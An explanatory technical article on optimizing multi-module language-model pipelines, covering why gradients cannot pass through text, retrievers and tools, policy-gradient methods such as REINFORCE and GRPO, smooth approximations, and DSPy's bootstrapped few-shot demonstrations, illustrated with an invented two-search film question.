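# Optimizing AI pipelines that backpropagation cannot train: bootstrapped demonstrations and textual feedback from language models

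## What a compound AI system is and what it means to optimize one

A compound AI system, or pipeline, is a program that answers a query using several components, such as calls to a language model, a search engine or a calculator, joined by ordinary code. Optimizing one means changing its adjustable parts, especially the prompts for each language-model call, so that its final answers score higher on some measure of quality. These systems have no settled name, and *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 26 optimization methods, uses "compound AI system" as an umbrella term for what other papers call multi-agent systems, language model pipelines or language model programs.

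Businesses already use compound AI systems. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed such systems, and 16 of them used workflows whose steps the developers had fixed in advance. One of these systems, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks.

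### The parts of a pipeline

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Qwen3-8B, a model common in experiments on pipelines, has about eight billion weights. Many of the strongest models are available only as a paid service, through which the developer sends and receives text but has no access to the weights.

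The developer can always change the prompt, the text that the model receives. Its instruction says what to do, and its demonstrations are example inputs paired with the desired outputs. A model that receives a few demonstrations tends to follow their pattern on the next input even though its weights have not changed, an effect known as in-context learning. A module is a language-model call with its own prompt, inputs and outputs, and the surrounding code may run the same module more than once.

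Other components don't need a language model. A retriever is a search program that takes a query and returns the few passages in a collection that match it best. A tool call is any step where the pipeline runs another program (a calculator, a database, a retriever) and passes on the result.

### A question that takes two searches

Suppose a user asks, "Where was the director of *The Salt Lantern* born?" This example is invented. One passage names the film's director, Ines Valdoro, and another gives Valdoro's birthplace, so the pipeline has to find the first passage before it can look for the second. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, call this a compositional question and call the person or thing that links the passages, here Valdoro, the bridge entity. Compositional questions are the largest of the four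 types in their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and make up 86,979 of its 192,606 questions.

The example pipeline follows a short program in *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a programming framework for pipelines. Module 1 takes the question and any passages found so far, and writes a search query. The retriever returns passages. The code then runs module 1 again, with the same prompt and the new passages added to its input, and sends the second query to the retriever. Module 2 takes the question and all the passages and writes the answer. In total, the two modules make three language-model calls and the retriever runs two searches.

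Both prompts start out bare. Module 1 has the instruction "Given the passages and the question, write a search query", module 2 has "Given the passages and the question, write the answer", and neither has demonstrations. One run goes like this:

| Step | Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Module 1 | The question, no passages | Query: "The Salt Lantern film director" |
| 2 | Retriever | The first query | Passage A: "Ines Valdoro directed the 1961 drama *The Salt Lantern*." |
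| 3 | Module 1 | The question, passage A | Query: "Where was the director of The Salt Lantern born" |
| 4 | Retriever | The second query | Passage A again, and passage B: "Peter Hallam, a film director, was born in Leeds." |
| 5 | Module 2 | The question, passages A and B | Answer: "Leeds" |
| 6 | Metric | "Leeds" and the correct answer, "Coimbra" | 0 |

The first five rows are a trace, the record of what every component received and produced during one run. The sixth row shows the metric, the function that scores the final output. The metric here is exact match, which gives 1 if the answer equals the label (the correct answer on file) and 0 otherwise. A rollout is one run of the whole pipeline on one input, followed by scoring.

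The run went wrong at step 3, when module 1 repeated the question even though passage A had already supplied the director's name. The query "Ines Valdoro birthplace" would have retrieved the passage that reads "Ines Valdoro, a Portuguese filmmaker, was born in Coimbra." Instead, the retriever matched the words "director" and "born" and returned the passage about Peter Hallam, and module 2 answered with the only birthplace it had been given.

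The same problem occurs in real collections. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reproduces a case from 2WikiMultiHopQA, "Where was the director of film Rough Going born?", in which irrelevant passages about other directors share exactly those two words with the question. In *Regime-Conditional Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) traced the difficulty to the one sentence in the first passage that names the bridge entity. Adding the first passage to the search helped with such questions, and deleting that sentence from it lowered retrieval performance by 8.6 to 14.1 percentage points.

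Repeating the question often works, though. In Bacellar's tests on MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, searching with the question alone put the needed second passage among the top five results 64.4% of the time. A method that added the naming sentence where it seemed useful did so 69.6% of the time. A pipeline with this fault would therefore answer many questions correctly, and a developer who tried only a few might never notice the fault.

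### The problem in symbols

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a paper on an optimizer of that name, write a compound AI system as

$$\Phi = (M, C, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{Y}), \qquad M = \langle M_1, \dots, M_n \rangle, \qquad M_i = (\pi_i, \theta_i, \mathcal{X}_i, \mathcal{Y}_i).$$

Here $M$ is the list of modules. Each module $M_i$ has a prompt $\pi_i$, which includes the instruction and demonstrations, and a language model with weights $\theta_i$. $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ describe the form of the inputs and outputs, for the whole system and for each module. $C$ is the control flow, the code that determines when each component runs and what it receives. In the film example, $n = 2$ and $C$ contains the loop that runs module 1 twice.

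Write $\Pi$ for all the prompts together and $\Theta$ for all the weights. A task supplies pairs $(x, m)$, where $x$ is an input and $m$ is whatever the metric needs for scoring, such as the label. The metric $\mu$ returns a number between 0 and 1. Agrawal and colleagues allow both $\Pi$ and $\Theta$ to change, so that they can compare prompt optimization with training of the weights. With the weights held fixed, as Chen (2026) states the problem in *Simplicity Goes Far*, the goal is

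$$\Pi^* = \arg\max_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),\,m)\big] \quad \text{using at most } B \text{ rollouts.}$$

The goal is to find the prompts that give the highest average score over all inputs $\mathcal{T}$ that the task can produce, while running the pipeline at most $B$ times during the search. If the metric is exact match, the average is the probability of a correct answer.

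Nobody can compute that average exactly because it covers questions no one has asked yet, so the optimizer estimates it from a sample. For a pipeline that is right half the time, a score from 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so 100 rollouts per prompt cannot reliably separate two prompts that differ by 3 points. Developers also set aside a validation set, used only to choose among candidate prompts, and a test set, used to measure the final result. The test set is separate because the prompt that scores best in a long search does so partly by luck.

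Agrawal and colleagues used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task, with an average of 3,936 over six tasks, and used most of them for validation. Chen ran the same optimizer with GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model, and measured an average cost of $11.34 per task, including final testing. That is cheap for a short pipeline on a small model, but the cost grows with every call inside the pipeline. For the film example, 3,936 rollouts would mean 11,808 language-model calls and 7,872 searches. Calling a larger model or waiting on slow tools multiplies the cost and time again.

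The formula contains both text and numbers. The prompts are text, as is nearly everything that passes between components, including queries, passages and answers. The weights and the score are numbers, as are a few settings such as the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. Lee and colleagues also divide each component's adjustable parameters into textual and numerical ones.

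The optimization holds $C$ fixed. The code may still branch, for instance by skipping the second search when the first one has found enough, but the developer's branching rule does not change. Fixing $C$ is a choice about the scope of the problem. In *Adaptive-GEPA*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish prompt optimization inside a fixed program from full-program optimization, which may also rewrite the modules, control flow and tool use. Of the 26 methods in the survey by Lee and colleagues, 13 keep the structure fixed and 13 can alter it. One of the latter, MASS, optimizes prompts before structure because its developers found that better prompts brought gains more easily than searching over structures did.

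Even with $C$ fixed, the search space is enormous. An instruction of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take $10^{80}$ forms, and two such instructions $10^{160}$, almost all of them gibberish. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, call the problem intractable for this reason and list other difficulties: the score covers only the task as a whole, the optimizer has no gradients, and developers usually have small datasets and can afford few calls. Every practical method therefore searches for good prompts rather than the best ones.

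### Why tuning by hand does not scale

Most developers write their prompts themselves. In Pan and colleagues' 2025 survey of 53 deployed systems, 34% used prompts written entirely by hand, and another 45% used prompts that people drafted with a language model's help. Only 9% used a prompt optimizer. The developers Pan and colleagues interviewed preferred methods they could control and interpret, so ignorance of the alternatives doesn't fully explain the habit. Khattab and colleagues nonetheless liken writing prompts by hand to setting a classifier's weights by hand, and the film example shows why.

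The prompts in a pipeline depend on one another. A developer who sees the answer "Leeds" may well blame module 2 and add the line "If no passage gives the director's birthplace, answer 'unknown'." The answer becomes "unknown", but the score stays at 0. Even if the edit is good, it cannot improve the score until module 1 fetches the right passage, a difficulty that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues note for any method that changes one stage at a time. Editing module 1 is also difficult, because it uses the same prompt for both searches. Adding "Search for the person's name, not the film" would fix step 3 but break step 1, when the pipeline does not yet have a name to search for.

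How well a prompt works also depends on the model. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts for Qwen3-8B and then used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts raised its average score over six tasks by 9.00 points, most of the 12.19-point gain from prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Prompts transferred less well in other experiments. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), models gained 3.5 points on average from prompts derived from their own reasoning and 1.3 from prompts derived from another model's. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 transfers between models on chess puzzles, of which 31 helped, 16 hurt and 2 made no difference. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), transferring prompts among 11 models lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average on a test of logical inference between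 sentences.

A developer who changes models therefore has to retest every prompt and probably rewrite some. Pan and colleagues found a team that kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrading would have broken its workflow.

The developer of the film pipeline has questions and correct answers, but nobody has written down the correct second query for each question. Khattab and colleagues assume in general that labels exist for the final output at most. Someone could write the missing labels, but the 200 training questions in their two-search experiment would require 400 queries, each tested on the retriever, and a pipeline with different steps would need a new set. Without these labels, a developer who wants to know why a run scored 0 has to read its trace, and a few thousand rollouts produce a few thousand traces.

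### Two kinds of signal

An automatic method needs a learning signal to guide its changes, and Lee and colleagues sort methods by the form of this signal. A numerical signal is a score. A method can use it directly to keep or discard a candidate, or turn it into a training objective for the weights. Natural-language feedback is written advice from an additional language model. For the failing trace above, the numerical signal is 0, while the feedback might read "The second query should name Ines Valdoro, whom passage A identifies as the director." Lee and colleagues count 15 of the 26 methods they classify as numerical and 11 as based on written feedback, though a few use both.

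Training a neural network uses gradients to determine how to adjust each part, but gradients do not pass through text or a search engine. Two families of methods replace gradients for optimizing prompts. Bootstrapping, used by DSPy, runs the pipeline on training inputs and keeps each trace that passes the metric to use as a demonstration. Textual feedback, used by TextGrad, has a language model criticize the pipeline's outputs and rewrite its prompts.

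## Why gradients do not pass through text, retrievers and tools

Developers train neural networks with backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) note in *TextGrad* that a network's layers pass numbers to one another through smooth functions such as matrix multiplication. A small change in a weight therefore makes a small change in the output. The components of a pipeline instead pass text to one another, and a small change in a weight usually leaves that text unchanged but occasionally replaces it with different text.

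### The chain rule in a two-layer network

Consider a two-layer network with one weight per layer. The first layer multiplies the input $x$ by $w_1$ to get $h$, the second multiplies $h$ by $w_2$ to get the output $y$, and the loss $L = (y - t)^2$ measures how far $y$ is from the target $t$. With $x = 2$, $w_1 = 0.5$, $w_2 = 3$ and $t = 5$, we get $h = 1$, $y = 3$ and $L = 4$.

The chain rule gives the effect of $w_1$ on the loss as a product, with one factor for each step between them:

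$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial w_1} = 2(y-t)\cdot w_2\cdot x = (-4)(3)(2) = -24.$$

Raising $w_1$ by 0.01 should therefore lower the loss by about 0.24, and recalculating the network gives 0.236. The path from $w_2$ to the loss is shorter, and the gradient is $(-4)\cdot h = -4$. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works back, so it computes the factor $-4$ once and uses it for both weights. Training then moves each weight a little against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, $w_1$ becomes 0.74 and $w_2$ becomes 3.04, the output rises to 4.50, and the loss falls from 4 to 0.25.

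Real networks have billions of weights and nonlinear functions between the layers, which add factors to the chain-rule product but don't change the method. If any factor is zero, the whole product is zero, and if any factor doesn't exist, the product doesn't either.

### The film pipeline, run backwards

In the failed run about *The Salt Lantern*, a bad second query from module 1 led to the wrong answer, "Leeds". To improve module 1's prompt $\pi_1$ by backpropagation, a developer would need

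$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial \pi_1} = \frac{\partial \mu}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial P}\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial q_2}\cdot\frac{\partial q_2}{\partial \pi_1},$$

where $q_2$ is the second query, $P$ the passages and $a$ the answer. (The prompt also affects the first query, which adds another product with the same problems.)

| Component, from last to first | Factor | Value |
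|---|---|---|
| Metric | $\partial\mu/\partial a$ | Zero: "Leeds" scores 0, and so does every other wrong answer |
| Module 2 | $\partial a/\partial P$ | Zero or undefined: the answer stays "Leeds" or becomes another word |
| Retriever | $\partial P/\partial q_2$ | Zero or undefined: the list of passages stays the same or changes abruptly |
| Module 1 | $\partial q_2/\partial \pi_1$ | Undefined: the prompt and the query are both text |

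If the models run behind an API, the derivatives inside modules 1 and 2 are also unavailable. The pipeline therefore has four obstacles to backpropagation, and fixing one often leaves the others in place.

**The prompt is discrete text.** Gradient descent changes numbers by small amounts. It can adjust a model's weights this way, but it can't add 0.01 to a prompt such as "Write a search query". The model does turn each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the gradient with respect to those numbers exists. But a small step along that gradient produces a list that doesn't correspond to any token.

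**The modules pass on sampled tokens.** Suppose module 2 gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.80 and "unknown" 0.20. A small change to its weights might raise 0.80 to 0.81, and this probability has a gradient, but the metric still receives "Leeds". If the model always picks the most probable token, the operation is an argmax, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere (*Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing*, 2026). If it samples from the probabilities, the answer also depends on the random draw.

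**Retrievers, parsers and tools change their output in jumps.** Many retrievers turn the query and every passage into vectors and return the passages with the highest similarity scores. Suppose the Hallam passage scores 0.62, the Valdoro passage scores 0.55 and the list has room for only one. Raising Valdoro's score has no effect on the list until it passes 0.62, when Valdoro replaces Hallam. *CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls this a broken gradient, because the answering model's error gives the retriever no information about which documents would have helped. Parsers that accept or reject a piece of code and exact-match scoring also jump in this way.

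**A model behind an API exposes no weights or gradients.** The provider could compute the derivatives inside its model but returns only text. Switching to a model with downloadable weights removes this obstacle, but the queries are still text and the retriever's results still change in jumps.

### The average score does have a gradient

Gradients can still train some of the models inside a pipeline, even when they cannot pass through the whole pipeline. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists methods that train the weights of such models, and *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) trains some of its components with reinforcement learning, which uses gradients. Both papers nevertheless make general statements that are too strong. Lee and colleagues write that compound AI systems consist of non-differentiable components "and thus require novel optimization methods", and *OPTIMAS* goes further,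 stating that "gradient-based optimization cannot be used" for such systems.

Reinforcement learning works here because the average score over many runs changes smoothly with the weights, even though the score of each run jumps. For example, if a weight change makes module 1 write the good query 51% of the time instead of 50%, the average score rises slightly.

Let $\tau$ stand for a trace, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability when the models have weights $\theta$, and $\mu(\tau)$ for its score. For a given question, the average score is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\mu(\tau)$. Its gradient follows in two steps, the second of which uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$:

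$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau \mu(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\mu(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The last expression is an average over runs, so a developer can estimate it by running the pipeline. For each run, backpropagation computes how the weights would have to change to make that run's text more probable, and the result is multiplied by the run's score. This requires no derivative of the metric. The method is called the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE. ("Score function" is the statistical term for $\nabla \log p$ and is unrelated to the metric.) *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) shows that the estimator remains valid when the sampled quantity is discrete and the function that scores it is discontinuous.

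The retriever drops out too. The log-probability of a trace is a sum over its steps, and the retriever's behaviour does not depend on the language models' weights, so its term has a gradient of zero. With $x$ for the question and $A$ for the passage from the first search, the film pipeline needs only

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(q_1 \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(q_2 \mid x, A) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid x, P).$$

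Each term belongs to one language-model call, and ordinary backpropagation inside that model computes it. The search engine can be a complete black box.

### One choice between two queries

The drawback of this method is noise, as a small example shows. Suppose module 1 chooses between two queries at the second search. "Ines Valdoro birthplace" leads to a score of 1, and repeating the question leads to a score of 0. A number $\theta$, called a logit, sets the probability of the good query as $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$, the two queries are equally likely.

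The average score equals $p$, so the true gradient is $p(1-p) = 0.25$. A developer who doesn't know this formula has to estimate the gradient from runs. $\nabla \log p$ is $1 - p = 0.5$ when the module picks the good query and $-p = -0.5$ when it picks the bad one. Multiplying this by the run's score gives an estimate of $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ for the good query and $0 \times (-0.5) = 0$ for the bad one. These estimates average 0.25. With 100 runs, the standard error is 0.025, a tenth of the gradient.

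Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every score reduces the noise without changing the average estimate. With a baseline of 0.5, the good query gives $(1 - 0.5) \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and the bad one gives $(0 - 0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$, so every run yields the exact gradient. The noise cancels completely here because of the numbers in this example. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables, and a real trace can contain thousands of sampled tokens. Rare successes also make the estimate noisier. If module 1 wrote the good query once in 100 runs, the estimate without a baseline would be zero in the other 99.

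### GRPO: comparing runs on the same question

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used descendant of REINFORCE, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, gets its baseline from a second neural network that predicts the score and is usually about as large as the model in training. GRPO needs no second network. It answers the same question several times and compares the results. If the group has $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

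$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

For four outputs with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful output gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. Every token in an output receives that output's advantage. Training then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

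where $|o_i|$ is the length of output $i$ in tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clipping removes the incentive to change any token's probability very far in one round. The last term penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference version of itself. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question.

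When every output in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the probability that the model answers the question correctly and $G$ is the number of outputs in the group. For a question the model gets right 5% of the time, that is 66% of groups of eight. Across the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, it is 44% of groups of the same size. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more.

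Bay and Yearick show that, for rewards of 1 or 0, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. With graded rewards, it can also change the average direction of the update, as *GradAlign* (2026) shows with a counterexample. In a group of two, rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same advantages, $+1$ and $-1$, as rewards of 1 and 0. A pipeline whose metric gives partial credit would therefore give a trivial difference in score the same weight as a decisive one.

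### Several modules, one score

GRPO compares a model's outputs for the same prompt. In a pipeline, runs diverge after the first call because different first queries retrieve different passages, which give the next call a different input. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) adapts GRPO by grouping calls from the same place in the program.

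For four runs of the film question, the first calls to module 1 form one group, the second calls form another, and the calls to module 2 form a third. Each call gets the score of its run. If a run stops before its second search, the method can fill the missing place in that group by repeating another member. Ziems and colleagues also tried keeping each run whole and applying its advantage to every token that any module produced.

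The grouped calls may not be comparable. In the film pipeline, if the first search fails to find passage A, no second query is likely to make the run succeed, yet a sensible second query still gets an advantage of $-0.58$. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) argues that comparisons within a group are ill-defined once earlier modules have produced different inputs, and normalizes rewards over the whole training batch instead.

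The choice of baseline also matters. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that using a single mean and standard deviation for all modules can make the gradients spike. Suppose nine of ten runs succeed, and the pipeline calls a checking module in only two runs, one success and the one failure. The shared statistics (mean 0.9, standard deviation 0.3) give that module advantages of 0.33 for the success and $-3$ for the failure. Statistics from its own two calls give 1 and $-1$. In the paper's experiments, separate statistics for each module largely eliminated the spikes and improved average accuracy on multi-step search by 15.2% over standard GRPO.

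Ziems and colleagues tested their version of GRPO on three programs that make one to eight language-model calls per run, using two open models of about eight billion weights. It raised the average score from 66.3 to 71.2. Some of the improvement came from the skill that module 1 lacks. On a claim about a television series, the untrained program searched with a full sentence and found none of the three relevant documents, while the trained one searched with a string of names and found all three.

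That gain took 36,000 rollouts (750 training steps, with 4 examples per step and 12 rollouts per example) and an average of 18.7 hours on two H100 processors. MIPROv2, an optimizer that changes only the prompts, reached 70.0 in 1.4 hours on one H100. The difference of 1.2 points took about 27 times as much processor time. Agrawal and colleagues report that work with GRPO typically uses tens of thousands of rollouts or more, and their own prompt optimizer, GEPA, beat GRPO on average with far fewer.

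All these methods need the probability of each sampled token and the ability to change the weights, so they cannot train a model behind an API. They also do not change the prompts. A single score for the whole run does not show which call was responsible for it, and Wu and colleagues address this by learning a separate reward for each component.

### Replacing the jumps with smooth approximations

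A developer can avoid much of REINFORCE's noise by making the jumps smooth. Instead of choosing one token, a module can pass on a blend of all of them, and ordinary backpropagation can then run through the blend. The usual recipe is the Gumbel-softmax, which *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* applies to choices between branches of a network. If the options have logits $h_1, \dots, h_K$ and $g_1, \dots, g_K$ are random draws from a fixed distribution, option $k$ gets the weight

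$$\pi_k = \frac{\exp((h_k + g_k)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp((h_j + g_j)/T)}.$$

(These $\pi_k$ are mixing weights, not prompts.) The temperature $T$ controls how close the blend comes to a single choice. With logits of 1 and 0 and no noise, $T = 1$ gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while $T = 0.1$ gives the first option a weight of 0.99995. But the derivative of the first weight with respect to its logit shrinks from 0.20 to 0.0005, so less gradient remains as the blend approaches a single choice. Training often starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports that lowering it too quickly severely degraded performance.

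The method assumes that the next component can accept a blend. A language model can take a weighted average of token embeddings, although its training included none. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trains models to reason in blended tokens, uses Gumbel noise partly to keep the blends close to real vocabulary. A web search engine cannot accept a query that is 73% "Valdoro" and 27% "director", so the gradient cannot pass through it.

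A straight-through estimator keeps the real choice when the program runs and uses the smooth version only for the gradient. He and colleagues write it as

$$Z = Z_{\text{hard}} + \big(Z_{\text{soft}} - \mathrm{SG}(Z_{\text{soft}})\big),$$

where SG marks a value that backpropagation treats as a constant. The two soft terms cancel in the forward direction, leaving the hard choice, and the gradient flows through the soft term that SG does not cover. The price is a gradient that belongs to a different function from the one the program computed. It points in a useful direction only as long as the two functions behave alike.

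### Soft prompts and gradient-guided token search

The prompt can also become continuous. A soft prompt replaces the words of an instruction with adjustable vectors the same size as token embeddings, and backpropagation tunes these vectors while the model's weights stay frozen. This works well as long as the prompt doesn't have to be turned back into text. But the vectors have no meaning for a different model, and nobody can read them or send them through a text API. Ziems and colleagues note that some methods project the result back to tokens. The nearest tokens may lie some distance from the tuned vectors, so the projected prompt can lose what the tuning gained.

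Gradient-guided token search only tries prompts made of real tokens. For each position in the prompt, the gradient with respect to the embedding roughly predicts how the loss would change if another token replaced the current one. This prediction assumes that the loss changes almost linearly between one token's embedding and another's, which is often false, so the search uses it only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on each replacement and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

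Both techniques need open weights and a smooth loss, such as the probability of a correct output. The correct answers in the dataset provide such a loss for module 2, but module 1 has none because the developer lacks labels for the queries.

### Training the retriever together with the answering model

Retrievers have the longest record of joint training. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) removed the jump by averaging over passages instead of choosing one. Their model computes the probability of the answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

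$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z),$$

where $p_\eta$ is the retriever's probability for passage $z$ and $p_\theta$ is the answering model's probability for $y$ after reading it. Suppose the retriever gives the Hallam passage 0.6 and the Valdoro passage 0.4, and the answering model gives "Coimbra" a probability of 0.01 after the first and 0.90 after the second. The total is $0.006 + 0.36 = 0.366$. Shifting probability towards the Valdoro passage raises the total smoothly, so the retriever gets a gradient without anyone labelling the right passage. On the Natural Questions benchmark the jointly trained system answered 44.5% of questions correctly, against 41.5% for an earlier system that used the same kind of retriever.

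The sum covers only the top $k$ passages, 5 or 10 during training. In the failed film run, the Valdoro passage was not on the list, so this gradient could not have promoted it. Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, point out more generally that such a gradient reweights the items already selected but does not directly indicate which others to select. They treat the selected set as a random draw and derive an exact gradient for the average loss, which combines an ordinary gradient for weighting the selected items with a REINFORCE term for choosing them. The REINFORCE term is noisy, and the best results came from giving it less than full weight, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

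*Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to reach missing passages. During training, a second retriever sees both the question and the correct answer and proposes passages, which a sampling step accepts or rejects. The main retriever and the answering model then learn from the accepted passages as if they were labels. With "Coimbra" in its input, the second retriever would have a fair chance of finding the Valdoro passage. The method scored 51.05% on Natural Questions, a relative gain of 4.1% over an earlier method that also used a second retriever.

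The size of the collection also makes joint training difficult. A retriever stores a vector for every passage, and each update to the network that produces these vectors makes the stored ones out of date. Lewis et al., working with 21 million passages, froze that network and trained only the question encoder. Cao et al. recomputed all the vectors at regular intervals, but training had to pause each time. He et al. compressed every document into a few fixed vectors, which both the retriever and the answering model read in place of the text. A straight-through estimator for the selection step lets gradients from the answering model's error reach the part that encodes the question.

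All of these systems need open weights for the retriever and the answering model, and they search directly with the user's question. When another language model writes the query, as module 1 does, the gradient cannot reach that model's weights because the query's words are sampled.

### Which parts need a different optimizer

Backpropagation can still train any model in the pipeline whose weights the developer has. It needs either correct outputs for that model or, with REINFORCE or GRPO, a score for the whole run. Prompt text, models behind an API, and tools that accept only ordinary input need a different optimizer. For these parts, a developer can try alternatives and keep the ones that score well, or get advice on what to change. Reinforcement learning can train a model to edit prompts, but the gradient improves the editing model, and the prompts themselves still change by trial and error.

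The two kinds of optimizer also work together. When Ziems and colleagues optimized the prompts with MIPROv2 and then trained the weights with GRPO, the average score reached 73.4, higher than with either method alone. They suggest that better prompts help by producing more successful runs early in training, since GRPO can learn only from groups that contain both successes and failures.

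## Bootstrapped demonstrations: learning from runs that succeeded

A pipeline that usually fails may still succeed now and then, and a successful run contains an example of every step done well enough to reach the right answer. If module 1 once writes "Ines Valdoro birthplace" and the run ends in "Coimbra", that query can go into module 1's prompt as a demonstration, although no person wrote it. Bootstrapping collects such examples, and the simplest optimizer in DSPy that does so is BootstrapFewShot. ("Few-shot" means that a prompt contains a few demonstrations. A "zero-shot" prompt has none.)

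### From one successful run to three demonstrations

BootstrapFewShot involves two programs. The teacher runs on the training inputs, and the student receives the resulting demonstrations. By default the teacher is a copy of the student, so the pipeline supplies its own examples. A documentation page, DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, describes the procedure, which in simplified form is:

```
teacher = copy of student              # unless the developer supplies one
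if teacher is unoptimized:
    give teacher up to 16 labelled training examples

for example in training_set:
    if 4 traces have passed: stop
    for attempt in 1..max_rounds:      # default: 1
        remove example from teacher's own demonstrations
        run teacher on example's input, recording the trace
        if metric(example, output, trace) passes:
            for each module call in the trace:
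                save its inputs and output under that module's name
            go to the next example

for each module in student:
    demonstrations = up to 4 saved ones,
                     then labelled examples, up to 16 in total
```

Suppose the teacher gets the film question right. Its trace contains three language-model calls, and each becomes a demonstration:

| Goes to | Inputs | Output |
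|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | The question, no passages | "The Salt Lantern film director" |
| Module 1 | The question, the passage naming Valdoro as director | "Ines Valdoro birthplace" |
| Module 2 | The question, that passage and the one about Valdoro's birth | "Coimbra" |

The metric compares only "Coimbra" with the label, and it accepts or rejects the whole trace. The program has recorded which module made each call, so an accepted trace is easy to split by module. The retriever gets no demonstrations, but the passages it returns appear in the modules' inputs.

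Removing the current example from the teacher's demonstrations prevents the teacher from copying the answer. Bootstrapping stops once four traces have passed, and these first four may not be the best, so the order of the training set matters. According to DSPy's reference page, retries, if the developer allows them, run at temperature 1.0 to produce different traces. The labelled examples that fill the remaining places contain only the dataset's fields, so those for module 2 have a question and an answer but no passages, and those for module 1 have a question but no query.

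A metric that gives partial credit also needs an explicit threshold. Without one, DSPy treats any nonzero score as true, so a run that scored 0.1 would supply demonstrations.

### How the filter labels steps that nobody annotated

Khattab and colleagues compare the procedure to rejection sampling, which draws samples from a distribution and discards those that fail a test. Write $p(\tau \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher produces trace $\tau$ on input $x$, and $\lambda$ for the score needed to pass. The traces that survive follow the distribution

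$$p(\tau \mid x, \text{pass}) = \frac{p(\tau \mid x)\;\mathbb{1}[\mu(\tau) \ge \lambda]}{P(\text{pass} \mid x)},$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The test concerns only the final answer, but it also changes which intermediate steps are common among the survivors.

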